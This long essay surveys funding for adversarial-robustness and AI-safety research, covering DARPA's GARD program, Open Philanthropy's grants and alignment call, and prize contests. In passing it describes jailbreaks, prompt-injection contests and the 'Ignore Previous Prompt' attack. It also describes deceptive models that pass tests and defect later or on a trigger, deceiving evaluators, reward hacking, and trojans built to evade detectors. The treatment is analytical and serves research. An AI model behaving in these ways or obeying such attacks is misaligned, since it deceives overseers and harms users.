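Shortly before work began, Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over the program Siegelmann had announced. He described this in *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative podcast interview from the year before the program ended, and said he thought GARD had 15 partners. Universities did most of the work, including most of the new algorithms, while IBM, the nonprofit MITRE and the contractor Two Six Technologies did most of the testing.

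Draper said that self-driving cars kept him up at night. As an example of a real attack, he described how attackers had fooled an AI malware detector sold by a security company. That is better evidence of a threat than altered stop signs in a laboratory, but GARD required defenses only for images, sound and video, not for software files.

He also said that GARD studied how an adversary could break a system, not the dangers of AI that works as its developers intended. Whether people should use a system that "behaves as advertised" was, he said, a question for policymakers.

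HigherGov has records of DARPA awards to the University of Southern California (*HR00112020009*), the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (*HR00112020003*) and the University of Maryland (*HR00112020007*).

| Recipient | First commitment | Total | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Southern California | $880,000 | $4,859,695 | January 2020 to May 2024 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $174,000 | $3,088,765 | December 2019 to February 2024 |
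| University of Maryland | $186,000 | $3,077,884 | December 2019 to May 2024 |

Together these awards came to about $11 million. Each initially ran for 12 months, the length of phase 1, and DARPA then extended it into 2024. DARPA was evidently satisfied enough with all three teams to keep paying them. This does not prove that they met the numerical goals, because DARPA had said it would consider a missed goal alongside its other measures.

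Maryland's GARD project was called "Repelling Evasion and Poisoning Attacks: A Principled Way Forward", according to the University of Maryland's *Associate Perotto Professor Tom Goldstein receives $3.2 M DARPA Award*. Goldstein led a team of six professors. Maryland Today reported that one goal was to create defenses that performed well in tests and came with a mathematical proof that certain attacks could not succeed. Another was to extend theoretical work that Goldstein and his colleague John Dickerson had already done.

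Intel led another team, with the Georgia Institute of Technology, in what the company called a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. The team planned to protect object detectors, which find and label the things in a picture, by using "coherence", the idea that a detector's labels should make sense across the image, over time and in context. For example, a detector that labels something a bus in one video frame and a bird in the next has probably made a mistake. Georgia Tech said in its announcement that nobody knew of a real-world attack on object detectors.

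Research papers reveal other recipients. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) credits GARD under a code ending in "FP-052". If "FP" stands for "full proposal" and DARPA numbered these in order, it received at least 52. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), which is about classifiers that can decline to answer, credits GARD with supporting three of its authors.

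That paper also lists grants from the Air Force, the Army and NSF. Tramèr and colleagues thanked several funders for supporting their work on adaptive attacks, including NSF, Open Philanthropy and DARPA, though the DARPA contract number does not identify which program paid. Because both papers had several funders, neither can be attributed to GARD alone.

### Tools for testing defenses

GARD's clearest achievement was a set of free tools for testing defenses. DARPA (2021) announced four of them that December:

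- **Armory**, the testbed, lets a researcher run a defense against known attacks in a chosen scenario, change the scenario and repeat the test.
- **The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)** is a software library of attacks and defenses, on which Armory relies.
- **APRICOT** is a dataset for testing object detectors against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that someone places in a scene to confuse a detector.
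- **Google Research's Self-Study repository** contains defenses that researchers already know to be broken, so that people can practice finding out why.

Draper said in the announcement that researchers needed the practice because they often believed a defense would work against many attacks, then discovered that it failed when the attack changed slightly. He wanted them to imitate cryptographers, who publish their systems and let others try to break them.

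GARD built partly on earlier work. DARPA acknowledged that ART began outside the program, which then added datasets and evaluation methods. Because of that origin, ART also includes attacks that copy a model or reveal private information about its training data, which GARD's own teams could not study. *APRICOT* (2019) came out in December 2019, the month the Maryland and Toyota awards began, so work on the dataset must have started earlier.

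By 2023, Armory could test image classifiers, object detectors, systems that track several objects at once, speech recognition and speaker identification, according to slides by Two Six Technologies (2023). It therefore covered all three sensor types DARPA had required. Draper wanted ART to serve people who build AI systems and Armory to serve those who test them, including government agencies and companies that buy systems from others. He noted that a Linux foundation for AI projects had promoted ART to its "graduated" level because of how actively people were developing and using it.

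Researchers used the program's test data in work on new defenses. *PatchZero* (2022) describes a method that finds the pixels belonging to a patch and blanks them out before the detector sees the image. A version trained only on square patches found and removed the diamond, octagon and rectangle patches in Dynamic APRICOT, a dataset from Armory. Training on one type of attack also worked fairly well against the other types tested.

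The method still sometimes missed a patch whose texture resembled the background, left some of the harmful pixels in place, or blocked out part of the picture that the model needed. The first failure is the most worrying, because an attacker who knows about the defense could design patches to blend in.

DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a notice from the Pentagon's operational testing office, introduced DARPA's program to people who test weapons and other equipment. In 2024, DARPA official Matt Turek said the program had given some of its tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which helps the rest of the Pentagon adopt AI, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. Because GARD had excluded military systems, the Pentagon still had to adapt the tools for its own use. DARPA later took up attacks on military AI in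 a separate call, SABER.

The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in its 2024 budget and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending. Draper had hoped that IBM would keep developing ART and Two Six Technologies would keep developing Armory, with a community of volunteers around them.

### Did any defense reach the goals?

DARPA seems never to have published a DFOM or DIBD score for any GARD defense. Its program page, *GARD*, describes the aims and tools but reports no results. Turek said that the program had "built state-of-the-art defenses", but DefenseScoop reported no figures from him. Even a state-of-the-art defense could fall far short of DARPA's final goal, which was to recover 95% of the lost accuracy.

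Outsiders cannot easily work out the scores from research papers either. *PAD* (2024), for example, tests a defense on APRICOT's 1,011 photographs and reports how often the attacks succeed. Calculating DFOM would also require the undefended system's accuracy on the same photographs, with and without an attack, and DIBD would also require the result for a baseline defense. So the public cannot tell whether any team met the final goals, or even the modest ones for phase 1.

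Draper said in his interview that people were getting better at defending systems and evaluating the defenses, but that "the practice is ahead of the theory". Cryptographers can say how much security a longer key provides, but machine learning researchers had nothing comparable. Theory was GARD's first objective, and about a year before its funding ended, Draper said there was "still a long way to go".

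He did not expect anyone to find a "silver bullet" defense that would work forever. He hoped instead that when a new attack appeared, developers would quickly share new defenses through ART. This is a sensible way to manage an arms race, but in 2019 DARPA had hoped to find defenses general enough that developers would not have to keep responding to new attacks.

Later research on patches does not suggest that anyone found a general defense. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) cites many methods that detect, mask or withstand adversarial patches, several of them with mathematical guarantees that apply only to patches. These methods may be useful, especially for a car that encounters stickers, but DARPA's original complaint was that defenses worked only against particular attacks.

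### Ranking image classifiers in 2026

Outside DARPA, researchers compare defended image classifiers on public leaderboards such as RobustBench. These usually limit how much an attacker can change each image, run the same automated attacks on every model and rank the models by the accuracy that remains. Using the same attacks makes it harder for developers to overstate a defense by testing it against a weak attack. But the rankings mostly measure robustness to small digital changes to still images, which DARPA thought researchers had already focused on too much, so a high rank is weak evidence of robustness to attacks that use sound, video or stickers on a sign.

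The ranking of models can also depend on the limit set on the size of the change, since one model may do better against very faint changes and another against slightly larger ones. *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) proposes a ranking that takes many sizes of change into account. For each image, several attacks search for the smallest change that makes a model fail. Plotting the model's accuracy against the size of the change then gives a curve, and a model with a larger area under this curve is more robust overall.

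The paper's proposed score, the Defense Optimality Index, is higher the closer a model comes to an imaginary one that handles each image as well as whichever real model in the group does best on it. Suppose model A fails on one image at a change of size 2 and on another at size 6, while model B fails at sizes 5 and 3. Both fail at 4 on average. The imaginary model would fail at 5 and 6, an average of 5.5, so both real models have room to improve even though they tie.

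Like DIBD, this index is relative. The best model in a weak group gets a good score even if an attacker can fool it easily, and adding a better model to the group can lower the other models' scores. A stronger attack would also find smaller changes that fool a model, so the measured robustness of any model may be too high. DFOM compares a defense with the same system's performance when it isn't attacked, which is closer to what a buyer of a self-driving car would want to know.

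## Open Philanthropy's robustness grants and its 2021 alignment call

In January 2021, about a year after GARD's teams started work, Open Philanthropy recommended $265,000 for Cihang Xie, a computer scientist at UC Santa Cruz, to study adversarial robustness. By October it had recommended eleven more university grants of this kind. That month it opened a funding call for research on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers intended. The call's list of research directions did not include robustness.

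### Twelve grants in ten months

| Recipient | University | Month (2021) | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | January | $265,000 |
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | February | $1,430,000 |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | February | $590,000 |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | February | $330,000 |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | February | $330,000 |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | February | $300,000 |
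| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | May | $330,000 |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | August | $330,792 |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | August | $330,792 |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | August | $320,000 |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | August | $87,829 |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | October | $730,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$5,374,413** |

The total is slightly more than the University of Southern California alone received under GARD. It uses Open Philanthropy's revised July 2023 figure for Raghunathan. Mądry received over a quarter of the money, and seven people early in their careers received about half.

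Most of the grants ran for three years, so the common amount of $330,000 came to about $110,000 a year. Xie received another $114,000 in 2023 for the salaries and other costs of two graduate students, according to Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*. So a typical grant probably paid for one or two students in a lab that already worked on robustness.

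Open Philanthropy described nearly all of this work as a way to improve AI safety. It said that Brendel would work on "robustness" in general. According to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, Jia's grant also covered out-of-distribution generalization, meaning good performance on unfamiliar data. But Open Philanthropy did not explain in the announcements how a classifier that resists doctored images would make advanced AI safer. Several announcements included a note that the staff who investigated the grant had reviewed the text but not written it, so the stock phrase about safety may not reflect their thinking.

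Open Philanthropy came closest to publishing a reason with an earlier contract that reimbursed four researchers, including Jacob Steinhardt, for $2,351 of computing costs in a study of attacks that developers had not foreseen. It said it believed the project would speed up progress in "adversarial, worst-case robustness", but it did not explain why robustness would help safety. In a separate $1,111,000 grant to Steinhardt's group at Berkeley, Open Philanthropy listed robustness beside value learning, which means getting machines to learn what people care about. The table omits that grant because outsiders can't tell how much of it paid for robustness.

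### Why a photo classifier might matter

Other people did publish arguments for the connection. Daniel Ziegler, who led a project on making language models extremely reliable, gave one on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, in the episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), and credited it to Paul Christiano. The argument splits alignment into two jobs. Developers have to give a system good feedback, even on work that is hard to judge, and make sure it never does anything catastrophic.

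The second job resembles adversarial robustness. Suppose developers could write a function $c(x,a)$ that equals 1 if taking action $a$ in situation $x$ would be a catastrophe and 0 if it would not. Ordinary training of a system $f$ only makes the average of $c$ small. What the developers need is for the worst case to be zero over the set $X$ of all situations the system might meet:

$$\max_{x\in X}\ c(x,f(x))=0$$

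The difference matters when a system makes very many decisions. If it fails catastrophically once in a billion decisions, and ten million copies each make a thousand decisions a day, there will be about ten catastrophes a day.

The maximum over $x$ plays the same role as the attacker in Mądry and colleagues' formula. Classifying photos is an easier version of the problem, because the permitted changes are small and everyone agrees on the right answer. If researchers cannot get a worst-case guarantee for a photo classifier, they have little reason to expect one for a general-purpose AI system, where $X$ is enormous and nobody knows how to write down $c$.

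Christiano thought adversarial training might help if the adversary looked for situations in which the system does something terrible, but he also saw why this might fail. Suppose it takes $2^N$ seconds to find the $N$th failure. A year of searching would uncover about two dozen failures, and a thousand times as much searching would add only ten. After release, the system would keep encountering situations that the adversary had never reached. Ziegler's group tried the approach on a model that continued pieces of fan fiction, aiming to ensure that no continuation ever involved an injury. People could still find ways to make it fail after a good deal of adversarial training.

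Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, examined a harder case in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. A model might work out what its developers want and behave well so that training does not change its real goals. Such a model would pass any test it recognized. It might wait to act on those goals until it saw something the developers can't fake, such as a message signed with a key that its owner has never shared. Hubinger built on Christiano's proposal to let the adversary describe a situation without having to produce it. An overseer would then judge how the model would be likely to behave in that situation, perhaps by examining its internal workings. Photo classifiers don't need this method because they don't recognize tests and change their behavior to pass them.

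Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defenses, sees the same problem in chatbots. His *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes how GPT-4 would refuse to explain how to end all humans, yet people could get an answer by rewording the request or adding a string of characters. Others got dangerous recipes by saying that their mother used to read the recipes aloud at bedtime. Such a model looks aligned in ordinary use, but Carlini says people want alignment in the worst case, which he compares to the question his own field has been asking.

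These arguments make robustness a useful model of alignment. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, went further and argued that many alignment methods depend directly on robustness. Developers often train a main system using a second model. For a chatbot, this may be a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to predict how much they would like an answer. The developers then train the chatbot to score as highly as it can. If the reward model overrates answers that sound confident and cite impressive but imaginary studies, training will push the chatbot toward those answers, so it in effect works as an attack on the reward model.

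FAR.AI rated how likely the main system was to exploit its helper under several alignment methods. It rated the risk high when developers train a system against a learned reward model, and low to medium for imitation learning, because a system that copies human examples has little reason to look for the helper's mistakes. FAR.AI acknowledged that people can correct the reward model during training, but worried that the main system would find new errors faster than people could fix them.

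FAR.AI's best evidence that the problem would not disappear as models improved came from KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. FAR.AI researchers trained an opponent using less than 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. They had chosen Go because they expected such a program to be unusually hard to exploit, since it trains only to beat adversaries. Photo classifiers also remained vulnerable. Against changes too small for people to see, a leading defense could guarantee only 54.6% accuracy on ImageNet, less than the 62% that a well-known network achieved on unaltered images in 2012.

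FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance of solving adversarial robustness before the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale), a 45% chance of solving it afterward, and a 35% chance of never solving it. These are subjective guesses, and FAR.AI set a low bar, counting a system as robust if attackers cannot in practice use it to cause a catastrophe.

Even so, FAR.AI did not recommend more academic work on defenses, because it thought the field already had plenty of attention and had made only modest progress. It preferred to look for alignment methods that would still work when some of the models involved were exploitable, an area few people were studying. So someone could accept the argument and still doubt that another grant to an adversarial robustness lab was the best use of $330,000.

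### Errors without goals

The main objection is that a classifier makes mistakes but has no goals. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) warn that misaligned AI systems more capable than people could learn goals that people would find very undesirable, and could act deceptively to earn higher reward. A classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit won't hide the mistake or resist when its developers correct it.

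Christiano drew much the same line, even though he had done much to make worst cases part of alignment. He called a failure benign if a system handles something unfamiliar badly, perhaps to an attacker's advantage, and malign if the system competently pursues an unintended goal. In his sense, a car that drives through a stop sign with stickers on it fails benignly, however bad the crash. He considered benign failures important but did not think it necessary, or even possible, to eliminate them in the worst case. He hoped to rule out malign failures, which a defense against altered images does not address.

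He also disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, over what adversarial examples show. Yudkowsky thought that training produces a function that mostly does what people want but has odd exceptions, which he called "squiggles", and that adversarial examples reveal them in today's models. In his view, a powerful AI would run into its own squiggles without any attacker, because the plans that best achieve a goal tend to be strange and unlike anything in training. He did not expect more computing power alone to remove the squiggles.

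Christiano guessed that a big enough model with enough data could probably learn to resist small changes to images. More importantly, he thought a system could be safe without perfectly matching what people intended. It would only have to stay well away from anything irreversible, much as a driver can keep clear of a cliff without knowing exactly where the edge is. One critic replied that this would not work for an AI doing something as large as helping to prevent a nuclear war, because avoiding disaster would then be part of every decision it made. I doubt that experiments on photographs could settle that disagreement.

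*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a later reply to Yudkowsky, interprets these errors differently. It describes an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a model only on adversarial examples, and the model then did well on unaltered pictures. The altered images must therefore have contained patterns that really help to distinguish one kind of object from another, although people don't notice them. On this view, the classifier has learned its task too well, in a way nobody intended. That looks a little like misalignment, since correct labels were not enough to teach the model what people had in mind, but the model still has no goal to pursue.

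Whether the analogy holds therefore depends on what the classifier is used for. An error in labeling photographs is just a wrong label, but if the classifier is a reward model, another system learns to seek out whatever the classifier overrates, and those mistakes can shape that system's goals. Christiano allowed for this when he said that even a slightly wrong guess about people's preferences becomes dangerous when a capable system optimizes for it.

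Research on this second case need not look much like the usual work on images. In *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, Goodfellow (2017) told an audience that small changes to pixels "are not the real problem". For alignment, he wanted researchers to think about inputs that a system would reach while gaming its reward.

### A call about what AI systems try to do

Open Philanthropy's October 2021 call started from AI systems' goals. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who wrote its section on risk, feared that AI systems more capable than humans would acquire bad objectives and seek power, until people lost most or all influence over the future. They warned that the section might not represent the views of the whole organization. Beckstead had also been an investigator on the grants to Xie and Brendel.

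They described four ways in which training by human feedback could go wrong. An AI system that manages a company's finances can illustrate them:

- **Inadequate human feedback.** The system proposes a tax plan too long and complicated for anyone to check, so its trainers reward it for looking sound.
- **Deceiving human evaluators.** The system has learned which accounts the trainers look at, and it moves losses into the others.
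- **Competent misgeneralization.** In training, raising reported profits always benefited the owners. Then conditions change, and the system skillfully raises reported profits at the owners' expense.
- **Deceptive misgeneralization.** The system behaves perfectly throughout training so that the company will put it to work, and only then pursues its own aims.

An earlier draft, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, treated the two kinds of deception as special cases of the other two failures. In Open Philanthropy's request for feedback on the draft, Beckstead and Bergal said they were unlikely to add or remove research directions. The final version moved the deadline from December 1 to January 10, 2022, and raised the maximum grant from $750,000 to $1 million over two years.

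The four directions stayed the same. Applicants could measure and forecast risks, or develop ways for people to give useful feedback on tasks that are hard to judge. They could also work on interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, partly to catch bad objectives that might only show up outside training. The fourth direction was trying to make models truthful and honest, so that trainers could learn from a model what its actions would lead to.

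Open Philanthropy used the word "robustly" when it defined alignment as the problem of creating systems that "robustly try to do what their designers intended". Here "robustly" describes how reliably a system tries, which can't be measured by counting errors such as misread stop signs.

The 2021 call came closest to the older meaning of robustness in its first research direction. While drafting that part, Open Philanthropy observed that larger models generally did better on existing tests of distribution shift, so it asked for tests on which greater size didn't help or made things worse. It especially wanted to test systems that carry out a coherent series of actions, because it expected the largest risks to come from those. Applicants proposing problems it had not listed were asked to argue that the failure would get worse as AI became more capable. A lab with a better defense for photo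 classifiers would have found that hard to show. The KataGo result, which came out after the deadline, might have helped.

This may be why robustness had no direction of its own. Open Philanthropy may also have thought that its existing grants covered the subject. It doesn't seem to have given a reason.

Applicants had to write two to five pages covering their plan, the result they hoped for and an "explanation of impact". In the last part they had to explain how the result would help avoid the failures above, or otherwise make it less likely that power-seeking AI would take control from humanity. Open Philanthropy told them to spend most of the proposal on the first two parts, but said it would examine the third critically. Applicants could still relabel existing work to fit, but they would have to invent an argument as well as change the vocabulary. For its robustness grants, Open Philanthropy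 had made the connection to safety itself, at least in public, and had done so in a single phrase.

Once funded, grantees had fewer obligations than DARPA's teams. They had to submit a three-page progress report every six months and a final report, but they had no numerical targets to meet.

### Where the $14.5 million went

Open Philanthropy recommended $14,459,002 for the winners in April 2022, about 2.7 times the total of the twelve robustness grants. *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients but not the amount each received. If the list is complete, the average was about $600,000.

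| Direction | Named recipients | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 7 | Samuel Bowman (New York University), Yoav Artzi (Cornell) |
| Truthful and honest AI | 7 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Dan Klein (UC Berkeley) |
| Interpretability | 6 | David Bau (Northeastern), Roger Grosse (Toronto) |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 | Michael Wellman (Michigan), David McAllester (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago) |
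| Other | 2 | Chelsea Finn (Stanford), James Payor |

The research direction on measuring risks, which had the most room for robustness, had only two winners. Open Philanthropy did not publish the number of applications, so it is impossible to tell whether few people applied or few proposals were good. Nineteen of the 24 recipients worked at universities or similar institutes. The call reached academics, including several in language processing, where researchers were already working with the kind of model Open Philanthropy cared about.

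None of the 24 had received one of the twelve robustness grants, even though MIT, Stanford and Berkeley appear on both lists. As far as the public record goes, Open Philanthropy had not at that point asked its robustness grantees to turn to misalignment.

Open Philanthropy also kept paying for robustness. In July 2022, it recommended $343,235 for Raghunathan, by then at Carnegie Mellon, to study adversarial examples. Chaowei Xiao of Arizona State University got $200,000 the next month, according to Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*. Good Ventures reported in March 2024 that the unspent $180,707 had moved with Xiao to the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Xie's second grant followed in January 2023. In February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $575,000 for Matthias Bethge's adversarial robustness research at Tübingen. These four grants brought its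 robustness total since January 2021 to $6,606,648, not counting the $5 million it put toward NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program.

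## Prizes and competitions for machine learning safety, 2021 to 2025

A month before Open Philanthropy opened its alignment call, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) sorted the field under four headings, one of which was robustness. Schulman and Steinhardt had helped to write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" five years earlier.

| Heading | Aim | Examples |
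|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand attackers, unusual situations and extreme events | A car that ignores a stop sign printed on a shirt |
| Monitoring | Detect misuse and discover what a model can do | Finding a hidden trigger that somebody planted |
| Alignment | Pursue human values that are hard to specify | A boat-racing program that actually tries to finish the race |
| Systemic safety | Use machine learning to reduce wider risks | Repairing insecure code, forecasting crises |

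Hendrycks and colleagues included two kinds of problem under robustness. The first was the rare, extreme event, or "Black Swan". They did not expect more data alone to solve it, because driving systems with petabytes of data still failed on odd road scenes. The second was "competent errors", such as when a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight picks the wrong destination. These errors are close to misalignment, since the system is skillfully pursuing the wrong goal.

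The other kind was adversarial robustness. Like Gilmer and colleagues, they wanted researchers to look beyond small changes to inputs and develop defenses against visible attacks and attacks the defender has not seen before.

Hendrycks and colleagues rated twelve problems for importance, neglectedness and tractability. They rated adversarial robustness the least neglected and placed it among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, though they said robustness to unforeseen attacks was still fairly neglected. By then Open Philanthropy had recommended eleven of its twelve robustness grants.

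### Safety work that also makes AI more capable

Hendrycks and colleagues concentrated on problems that greater capability would make worse, or that would get harder within the decade. They did not tell safety researchers to avoid improving AI in general. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika did so in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), arguing that safety research should have minimal capabilities externalities, which are side effects that make AI systems more capable overall.

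Taori and colleagues found that training an image model on far more data can make it more robust, but this would also make the model better at most other tasks. Companies already pay for such general improvements, which could bring the worst dangers sooner if those dangers come from very capable systems.

One way to separate the two effects is to measure a model's general ability $g$ and its score $s$ on a safety test. If $f(g)$ is the safety score that models of that ability usually get, the part that ability does not explain is:

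$$s-f(g)$$

Suppose a new model resists 70% of attacks and the old one resisted 50%. If other equally capable models typically resist 68%, about 2 points of the 20-point gain can be credited to the new method. Taori and colleagues made the same kind of correction for photo classifiers.

The rule is harder to apply when safety and capability depend on the same component. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to make learned reward functions harder to exploit. A developer with a more robust reward model could train a chatbot for longer before it began gaming its reward, and the chatbot would probably be both safer and more useful.

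### The prizes of 2022

The organizers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, used the four headings as topics for a $100,000 prize fund. According to *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, half the money was for the best papers and half was for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. These explanations had to engage with existing arguments about such risks or ways to reduce them.

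The second prize was for the explanation. A robustness researcher could compete for it by running experiments they had already planned and writing the analysis afterward. Some entrants probably learned something from reading the arguments, but the prize also made it easy to relabel existing research plans.

The workshop announcement defined robustness as "designing systems to be resistant to adversaries", which left out rare events. The fifth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, which advertised the same prizes, kept "unusual situations" in its definition.

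Of two best-paper winners, one dealt with robustness and the other with alignment. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) showed that simple handwritten text could make the language model GPT-3 abandon its task or reveal its hidden instructions. This is adversarial robustness, because GPT-3 was following an attacker's instructions rather than pursuing a goal of its own. In their abstract, however, Perez and Ribeiro called their attack tool a "prosaic alignment framework" and described GPT-3 as "easily misaligned". The other paper, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*, used penalties to stop an AI agent from causing side effects while it finished a task. This is an alignment problem, like that of a cleaning robot that breaks a vase while it works.

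Most of the prize money offered that year was for work unrelated to robustness. The newsletter also listed a $625,000 contest for forecasting world events, $250,000 for finding tasks on which larger models do worse, $100,000 for models that recognize moral ambiguity and $50,000 for detecting trojans (backdoors). The workshop, the only one of the five with robustness as a category, offered less than 9% of the combined $1,125,000. The newsletter also mentioned the FTX Future Fund's essay contest about the future of AI, with individual prizes of up to $1.5 million.

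The forecasting contest fits the agenda but is hard to reconcile with the rule about capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed forecasting tools as part of systemic safety, to help leaders make better decisions in a crisis. But predicting events well is a general ability that would help anyone with any kind of planning.

### Hunting for planted trojans

Open Philanthropy funded the prizes for the Trojan Detection Challenge, also at NeurIPS 2022. DARPA had treated backdoors as something a GARD defense must withstand, while Hendrycks and colleagues classed them as a monitoring problem. The contest took the monitoring approach, and entrants had to determine whether a trained model contained a trojan.

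*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition whose organizers trained thousands of small image classifiers and planted trojans in many of them, using a method that made the trojans harder to find. Entrants could compete to identify the infected networks, work out which wrong answer a trojan produced, or locate its trigger in the image. In a fourth track, they made their own trojans, which had to evade three known detectors.

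The detection score was the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen infected network a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 50%. The best existing detector scored 73.7%, and the winning team scored 99.98%. Winners also raised the score for naming the wrong answer from 55.7% to 98.6%. They did much worse at locating the trigger, and the best entry's guess had an overlap score of 28.4% with the real one, up from 6.6%.

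The organizers made a mistake in the fourth track. They ranked entrants by how low they could push the highest score among the three detectors, so teams had a reason to push scores below 50%. But a detector that scores 40% becomes a 60% detector if its user reverses its answers. If $a$ is a detector's score, the organizers should have used:

$$\max(a,\,1-a)$$

Mazeika and colleagues noticed this afterward and reported that the winning trojans were still harder to detect than the organizers' own. The episode caused no real harm, but it shows how quickly entrants will find the gap between a scoring rule and what the sponsor wanted.

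For the final round, the organizers planted new trojans using the method that had placed second in the fourth track. Existing detectors scored between 49% and 60%, barely better than guessing, while two entries scored 100%. A trojan that evades every known detector may therefore be easy for a new one to find. This is more encouraging than the arms race DARPA described, but the final used only small networks that read handwritten digits, and the contest did not include language models.

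In 2023 the organizers of the Trojan Detection Challenge added tracks for red teaming, which means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. That brought the contest closer to adversarial robustness. The contest page on CodaLab, *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), lists 128 participants in the red-teaming track for large models and 179 in the track for smaller models.

### SafeBench

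In November 2022, *What's Happening in AI Evaluation (Before the End of the Year)* (Schellaert, 2022) mentioned a new competition, SafeBench, that offered up to $500,000 for safety benchmark ideas. The competition does not seem to have announced any winners. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, opened a contest of the same name in March 2024 with $250,000 from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences.

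SafeBench asked for benchmarks in robustness, monitoring, alignment and "safety applications", which replaced systemic safety. The Center for AI Safety's *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement* required benchmarks to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities". NSF had used similar wording in its 2023 call, and researchers later tested whether popular safety benchmarks make this distinction. The judges also considered how beneficial progress on a benchmark would be and how easily people could evaluate the measurements, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

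The four judges were Hendrycks, Mark Greaves, Bo Li and Zico Kolter. Li had helped organize the Trojan Detection Challenge, and Kolter had received one of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants. The Center for AI Safety reported nearly 100 entries, with robustness the most popular category. It did not give each winner's category, so the last column below is a judgment.

| Winner | Prize | What it tests | Subject |
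|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read | Robustness |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Planted triggers in language models | Monitoring, or robustness in DARPA's sense |
| Cybench | $50,000 | Ability to solve 40 professional-level hacking exercises | Dangerous ability |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Text and images designed to get around a model's refusals | Robustness |
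| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Ability to exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications | Dangerous ability |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Ability to find errors in biology lab protocols | Dangerous ability |
| SAD | $20,000 | Whether a model knows what it is and when someone is testing it | Possibly dangerous ability |
| Poser | $20,000 | Ways to detect models that misbehave only when they are unlikely to be caught | Misalignment |

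Two of the eight winners clearly concern robustness, and they received $70,000, or 28% of the money. If backdoors count as robustness, the total rises to three winners and 48%. All three involve an attacker. None of the winners is about rare events that nobody caused on purpose, such as snow or flooded streets. Such events made up half of the robustness heading in 2021.

Four winners measure what a model can do, so "progress on the benchmark" is an odd phrase for them. A higher Cybench score, for example, means the model is better at hacking. Cybench is useful as a warning, and the US and UK AI safety institutes and Anthropic have all used it that way, but training a model to do well on it would work against the purpose of the prize.

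### Contests between attackers and defenders

Other sponsors paid for attacks directly. Microsoft offered $10,000 in a contest on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as an email. Each level combined a scenario, a defense and one of two language models. Teams earned extra points for solving a level early and for solving levels that most other teams failed to solve. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports 621 registered participants and 370,724 attempts.

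The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a larger contest in early 2025, in which people tried to make AI agents carry out 44 malicious goals. The Center for AI Safety reported thousands of participants and 1.8 million attempts. The ten highest-ranked attackers on Gray Swan's leaderboard each won about $2,600 to $9,300.

Amazon's 2025 challenge on AI coding assistants combined a grant with a prize. Five university teams built automated attackers and five built safe assistants (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, 2025). Each team got $250,000 in sponsorship and cloud-computing credits, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and the winners got more. The judging penalized assistants that refused too many harmless requests, a penalty absent from DARPA's two main GARD scores.

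### What prizes paid for

Sponsors award prizes after the work is done, so they can reward work that people would have done anyway. SafeBench accepted any benchmark released after the contest opened, including published papers. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released AgentDojo the year before it won and had already presented it at a conference, as described in Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025). The prize may have encouraged them, but other sources had already paid their salaries.

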